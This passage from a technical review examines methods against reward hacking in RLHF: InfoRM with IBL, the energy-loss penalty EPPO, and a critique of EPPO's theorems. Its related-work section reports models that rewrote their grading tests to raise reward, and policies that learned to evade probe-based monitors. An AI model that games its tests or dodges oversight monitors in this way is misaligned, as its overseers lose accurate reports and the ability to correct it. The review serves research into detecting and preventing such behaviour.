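For the main experiments in October 2025, the researchers trained the four models on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and GPT-4 compared the responses. Against a standard reward model with no KL penalty, InfoRM alone won 64% to 70% of comparisons on Anthropic-Harmless and lost less than 10%. Adding a KL penalty to the standard model changed the results. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the first-named method won and lost; the rest were ties.

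| Model | Helpful: InfoRM with IBL vs InfoRM | Harmless: InfoRM vs standard with KL | Harmless: InfoRM with IBL vs standard with KL | Harmless: InfoRM with IBL vs InfoRM with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
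| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 | 31.6 / 27.5 |

On harmlessness, InfoRM alone lost to the standard reward model with a KL penalty on Qwen2.5-7B and, narrowly, on Llama3-8B. Both losses recurred on PKU-SafeRLHF, a separate set of safety prompts. On these two models, a better reward model was not enough to replace a penalty on the policy. With IBL, InfoRM won more often than it lost on all four models, though by under seven points on Qwen2.5-7B.

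IBL added little to InfoRM on helpfulness, except on Mistral-7B. Its lead over InfoRM on Llama2-7B was four points, with nearly half of the comparisons tied, and the paper's tables give no margins of error. Miao and colleagues say that InfoRM had already removed visible hacking on these prompts, which would leave IBL little to fix. Results from the low-risk setting, which had two helpful prompts for every harmless one, fit that explanation. IBL led InfoRM there by 2.3 points on helpfulness and 8.7 on harmlessness.

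The last column suggests that much of IBL's benefit on harmlessness comes from having some penalty at all, since InfoRM with an ordinary KL penalty came within about four to six points of InfoRM with IBL. But on Anthropic-Helpful, InfoRM with IBL beat InfoRM with KL by 34 to 46 points. This is the strongest result in favour of IBL, and it would matter to a developer training one assistant on both kinds of prompt.

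### Which results are independent

Miao and colleagues also cite the low MOP of policies trained with IBL as evidence that IBL prevents hacking. But IBL penalises the distance that MOP measures, so MOP should fall whether or not the responses improve. The win rates are better evidence, because GPT-4 judges the text without seeing its latent vector. On Anthropic-Harmless, the win rate declined late in training with InfoRM alone and was more stable when IBL was added. GPT-4 also labelled fewer responses as hacked under IBL.

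The evidence about hacking under rival reward models, such as WARM and the ensembles, is weaker. Citing budget constraints, the researchers checked for hacking under these models only by looking for outliers in InfoRM's latent space. This favours InfoRM, because a policy trained against it may learn to exploit flaws that InfoRM's latent space can't represent, and those wouldn't show up as outliers. On all four models, GPT-4 preferred InfoRM with IBL to WARM and every ensemble, but these preferences don't show how often any of the policies were hacking.

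### Good responses that look unusual

RLHF is supposed to produce better responses than the SFT model's, but penalising outliers might also penalise responses that are much better. This risk is inherent in the method because InfoRM computes the reward from the latent vector alone, so a policy can't earn a higher reward without moving its responses in the latent space.

Miao and colleagues answer that normal responses stayed close to the SFT responses on every model and dataset. But "normal" means only that GPT-4 found none of the three faults, so the label doesn't single out excellent responses, which policies of this size may rarely have produced. One could check how often the test flags excellent responses by encoding answers from a much stronger model and running the test on them.

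Some arithmetic makes the objection less worrying for IBL. In 128 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of SFT responses from their own mean averages 128, so a typical response is already about 11.3 from the mean. If a response moves three more standard deviations in a single new direction, its squared distance rises to about 137 and its distance to 11.7. At $\gamma = 0.1$, this lowers the reward by only about 0.04. The policy can therefore improve in a few directions with little penalty, provided that it doesn't go to extremes.

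That leniency also makes some hacking hard to detect. If MOP used all 128 dimensions without the extra mapping, the threshold of 0.01 would correspond to a squared distance of about 168, and a typical response would have to move more than six standard deviations in one direction to exceed it. If a policy learned to add a little flattery to every answer, its responses might always stay well below that distance.

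## Energy loss in the model's final layer

InfoRM and IBL both judge a response by how a reward model represents it. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao and colleagues instead examined the policy itself. They found that its last layer behaves differently when it produces hacked responses, and they based a penalty on that difference.

### What energy loss measures

A language model of the size they used passes each token through about 30 layers. Every layer takes in a long vector of numbers and outputs another of the same length. Miao and colleagues call the sum of the absolute values in a vector its energy. The energy loss of a layer is the energy that enters minus the energy that leaves:

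$$\Delta E = \|h^{\mathrm{in}}\|_1 - \|h^{\mathrm{out}}\|_1$$

If (3, −1, 2) enters a layer and (1, −2, 1) leaves it, the energies are 6 and 4, and the energy loss is 2. The energy loss of a response is the average over its tokens. "Energy" here does not refer to physical energy.

The researchers claim that energy loss in the final layer rises gradually during PPO, and most in hacked responses. They saw the gradual rise in all four models they trained, in both dialogue and summarization. The rise came mostly from the output shrinking rather than the input growing.

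The researchers also compared responses from the same trained policy. Those that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked tended to have higher energy loss than the normal ones. Training time alone can't explain this difference, since the same policy wrote both groups. GPT-4 could not reliably recognise hacked summaries, so the researchers instead labelled summaries as hacked if they were outliers in InfoRM's latent space. The evidence for summaries therefore links one internal measurement to another. Two annotators checked 200 summaries and agreed with InfoRM's labels 95% of the time.

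Earlier layers sometimes showed similar trends, but only the final layer was consistent across models and datasets. Miao and colleagues suggest that the final layer captures richer meaning because it is closest to the output. This layer is also unusual before any RLHF. In *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, Shibata, Yano and colleagues found that in many open-weight models the direction of the internal vector changes little in the middle layers and then jumps around the last one. Pretraining amplifies this jump, so the final layer may stand out for reasons unrelated to meaning.

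### Before or after normalisation

In all four models, a normalisation step after the last layer rescales the output vector to a standard size before the model converts it into token probabilities. The energy loss paper never mentions this step, so it is unclear whether the researchers measured the output before or after it. One of their theorems equates a layer with a transformer block, and normalisation comes after the last block, which suggests that they measured the output before normalisation. The code promised in the paper would show which output they measured.

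The finding's meaning depends on whether the output is measured before or after normalisation. If it is measured before, halving every number in the output would raise the energy loss but leave the token probabilities practically unchanged, because normalisation would undo the halving. A smaller output could then accompany hacking without causing it. If it is measured after, the overall size of the vector is nearly fixed, so a lower sum of absolute values would mainly mean that a few dimensions dominate.

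### How EPPO works

Energy loss-aware PPO (EPPO) drops the KL penalty and subtracts the change in final-layer energy loss from the reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \eta\,\big|\Delta E^{\mathrm{SFT}}(x) - \Delta E^{\mathrm{policy}}(x)\big|$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. As an invented example, suppose $\eta$ is 35 and the SFT model's energy loss on some prompt is 0.50. If the policy writes a plain answer with a reward of 4 and an energy loss of 0.52, the penalty is 35 × 0.02 = 0.7, which leaves 3.3. If it writes a padded answer with a reward of 5 and an energy loss of 0.60, the penalty is 35 × 0.10 = 3.5, which leaves 1.5. EPPO therefore favours the plain answer, while ordinary PPO would favour the padded one.

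An answer with an energy loss of 0.40 would also receive a penalty of 3.5, because the formula uses the absolute value. Miao and colleagues treat a change in energy loss as equivalent to an increase, since energy loss kept rising in their experiments. The average did rise, but an individual response can have an energy loss below the SFT value and still be penalized.

The researchers compute and store the SFT model's energy loss for each prompt in advance, so EPPO, like IBL, takes less computation than a KL penalty. A KL penalty compares two models on the same text, but the stored value presumably comes from the SFT model's own response. If that response were unusual, EPPO would pull the policy toward an unusual energy loss.

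The penalty affects the policy only as part of a single number, the reward. PPO makes responses with a high total reward more likely, and the final layer changes as a side effect, not through a direct adjustment to restore its energy.

On Llama3-8B, the best values of $\eta$ were 35 for dialogue and 25 for summarization, which are surprisingly large for the formula as written. The model's internal vectors have 4,096 numbers, so an average change of 0.01 in their absolute values would shift the energy by about 41 and, with $\eta$ at 35, lower the reward by more than 1,400 points. The researchers probably rescaled something, perhaps by averaging over the vector instead of summing, but they don't mention it in the paper, so anyone reproducing EPPO would have to choose $\eta$ again.

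### Results

The researchers trained Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on the same kinds of dialogue and summarization data as in the 2024 InfoRM experiments. GPT-4 again judged each pair of responses in both orders. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that EPPO won and lost on Llama3-8B; the rest were ties.

| Comparison | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
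|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPPO vs SFT model | 72 / 9 | 69 / 11 | 62 / 14 | 81 / 9 |
| EPPO vs PPO | 76 / 7 | 78 / 10 | 68 / 12 | 66 / 13 |
| EPPO vs PPO with KL penalty | 59 / 11 | 46 / 21 | 51 / 20 | 57 / 18 |
| EPPO vs PPO with length penalty | 69 / 9 | 52 / 18 | 58 / 16 | 46 / 22 |
| EPPO vs WARM | 56 / 11 | 57 / 15 | 53 / 19 | 43 / 23 |
| EPPO vs ODIN | 61 / 11 | 44 / 22 | 56 / 16 | 35 / 26 |
| EPPO vs InfoRM | 40 / 21 | 48 / 20 | 39 / 25 | 38 / 25 |
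| EPPO and InfoRM vs InfoRM | 46 / 17 | 60 / 15 | 44 / 22 | 44 / 20 |

InfoRM was the strongest competing method on Anthropic-Helpful and AlpacaFarm, and ODIN on the other two datasets. EPPO beat both, but it penalizes the policy, while InfoRM and ODIN improve the reward model and were used without a penalty. EPPO's lead over InfoRM was largest on harmlessness prompts, which fits the group's later finding that InfoRM alone lost narrowly to a KL penalty on harmlessness prompts with Llama3-8B. The researchers also tried up to eight values of $\eta$ for each model and task but used InfoRM at its recommended settings.

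Combining EPPO and InfoRM increased the lead over InfoRM by 8 to 17 points, so the two methods seem to fix partly different problems. The paper doesn't compare the combination with EPPO alone, so it's unclear how much a developer who already uses EPPO would gain from adding InfoRM.

The KL penalty is the comparison that matters most in practice, because EPPO would replace it. These are EPPO's wins and losses against it on all four models:

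| Model | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59 / 11 | 46 / 21 | 51 / 20 | 57 / 18 |
| Llama2-7B | 49 / 22 | 56 / 21 | 41 / 26 | 55 / 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 / 26 | 36 / 34 | 41 / 21 | 49 / 21 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59 / 12 | 46 / 23 | 47 / 17 | 51 / 15 |

EPPO led in every comparison, though it nearly tied on the harmlessness prompts with Mistral-7B. On Llama3-8B, the researchers tried five KL weights from 0.0001 to 0.5, and EPPO led by at least 31 points at each weight on both AlpacaFarm and the summaries. A badly chosen KL weight therefore doesn't seem to explain the other results.

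Two human annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which response, preferred EPPO to the KL penalty by 49% to 19% on AlpacaFarm and by 51% to 20% on summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's preferences were similar, at 50% to 23% and 55% to 24%. These checks used only Llama3-8B and didn't include the harmlessness prompts or the comparison with InfoRM.

With ordinary PPO, the win rate against the SFT model fell sharply late in training. A length penalty delayed the decline, and a KL penalty prevented it but limited how high the win rate rose. With EPPO, the win rate rose higher and stayed there, and GPT-4 labelled far fewer responses as hacked.

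One of the paper's examples shows why limiting length isn't enough. When a user asked why serial killers got away with murder for so long in the 1970s and 1980s, the policy trained with ordinary PPO and the one trained with a length penalty both refused to answer. The EPPO policy discussed understaffed police departments, low public awareness and slow courts. Its answer also opened with a stray clause about the origins of religious beliefs, which the researchers don't mention in their comment on the example.

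These results are good evidence that EPPO works in this setting, but weaker evidence that energy loss is the mechanism behind hacking, because any penalty that keeps a policy close to the SFT model should reduce hacking to some extent. Applying the same penalty to a different layer would have been a useful control.

### Problems with the theory

Miao and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation: rising energy loss limits how much a response can depend on the prompt. They measure this dependence as the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ between the prompt $X$ and the response $Y$. Their Theorem 3 says that

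$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E + \alpha)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is the mean output energy minus the mean input energy.

By this definition, $\alpha$ is minus the mean energy loss. The expectation in the formula is therefore the variance of the energy loss, which a rise in the mean alone doesn't change. If three responses have energy losses of 1, 2 and 3, the variance is 2/3. If training raises them to 6, 7 and 8, the variance is still 2/3 and the bound stays the same.

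The researchers note that the bound falls as energy loss rises only while energy loss is below $-\alpha$. Above that threshold the bound rises, and they call the effect on relevance an open question. But the threshold is the mean energy loss, and hacked responses have unusually high energy loss, so they tend to lie above it, where the effect on relevance is unresolved. Fixing $\alpha$ at the SFT model's value wouldn't help, because PPO pushes energy loss above the SFT mean, where any further increase raises the bound.

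The proof also contains errors. A layer gives exactly one output for each input, and the proof represents this with a Dirac delta, a spike with infinite height, no width and an area of 1. One step removes a factor equal to this spike as though it were at most 1, but the spike is a probability density, which can exceed 1, unlike a probability. Another step replaces the mean input energy with the actual input energy and relies on the result not shrinking, but it can shrink if input and output energies rise and fall together.

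The theorem can't be right as stated. If every response had the same energy loss, the variance would be zero, and with $\sigma = 0.1$ the bound would be about −1.4, but mutual information is never negative.

Theorem 6, which Miao and colleagues added in a later version of the paper, replaces energy loss with the energy of the layer's output:

$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|H^{\mathrm{out}}\|_1^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

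This bound fits the experiments better, because the output shrank during training and a smaller output lowers the bound. But the proof still treats the Dirac delta as at most 1. It also derives a tighter bound from the variance of the output energy, then replaces the variance with the larger mean square. A smaller output lowers the bound only because of this replacement. If output energies fell from about 100 to about 80 with the same spread, the mean square would fall from roughly 10,000 to 6,400, but the variance would stay the same.

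The paper also interprets EPPO as a form of entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for varying its choices so that it keeps exploring. The proof assumes that each prompt has one fixed response. Under that assumption, $I(X;Y)$ equals the entropy of the responses across all prompts, so Theorem 3 would bound that entropy too. But entropy regularization concerns the randomness of the policy's choices for a given prompt, which the assumption sets to zero. The assumption also doesn't match the experiments, where the policy sampled its responses at a temperature of 0.8. Even a correct upper bound on entropy wouldn't stop it from falling.

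### Energy loss and relevance to the prompt

The researchers also measured relevance directly, and this evidence doesn't depend on the theorems. They used perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict, and calculated how much the prompt reduces it:

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y) - \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}$$

If a response has a perplexity of 20 on its own and 5 after the prompt, the score is 0.75. A stock refusal would read much the same after many other prompts, so its perplexity might fall only from 8 to 6, for a score of 0.25. In the three models they tested, responses with excessive energy loss tended to depend less on the prompt.

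This supports the idea that high energy loss accompanies generic text, but length could explain part of the link. Hacked responses are often long and repetitive, and the early sentences of a long response reveal its topic, which makes the rest easier to predict without the prompt. Comparing responses of equal length would help separate the effect of length from that of generic text. Relevance is also only one aspect of hacking, so flattery that refers closely to the user's question, or a confident wrong answer to it, could score well on this measure.

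### Other uses of internal representations

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues identify excessive variation in the size of a reward model's internal vectors as the main source of overoptimization. They studied a different network from EPPO's, so their work doesn't confirm the energy loss finding.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, developed a penalty on the policy that resembles EPPO but starts from a specific concept. They wrote pairs of sentences, none about programming, that differed in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two kinds of sentence to get a "shortcut" direction. They then trained small models on coding problems and let the models rewrite the tests that determined the reward. Responses that rewrote the tests scored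 much higher along this direction than honest attempts.

Their most effective penalty scales down the reward of responses with above-average shortcut scores. It cut the rate of hacking from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama-3.2-3B. Phi-4-mini's success rate on held-out problems, where it couldn't alter the tests, rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, compared with 15.2% for a model that never had access to the tests in training. A simpler penalty, based on another language model's judgment of whether a response was hacking, reduced the hacking rates to 31.6% and 23.6%.

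Wu and Tang made their penalty one-sided so that a policy couldn't earn extra reward by lowering its shortcut score. EPPO uses an absolute value, which also prevents this but penalises responses whose energy loss falls for harmless reasons.

A policy might also learn to avoid a penalty by changing its internal activity while it keeps hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) that simple penalties based on internal probes gave only limited protection because the policy learned to evade the probes, though better designs helped. EPPO could be vulnerable to similar evasion because a policy only has to keep one number close to its stored value.

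Other researchers use internal signals mainly for detection. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains classifiers to recognise hacking while a model is still writing. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate how a model's weights would have to change to make a given piece of reasoning more likely. They sort the results into two clusters and label each cluster after inspecting 16 examples. On logic questions, this detector had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of around 80%, compared with about 40% for a language model that read the reasoning. Using the detector to choose training examples also reduced hacking.

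No other team appears to have published a test of EPPO. Beigi and colleagues included InfoRM and a KL penalty in their comparison but not EPPO, and Wu and Tang didn't test it either. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call energy loss a "reliable, lightweight signal" of hacking, but they base this on the original paper's experiments and mutual information argument.
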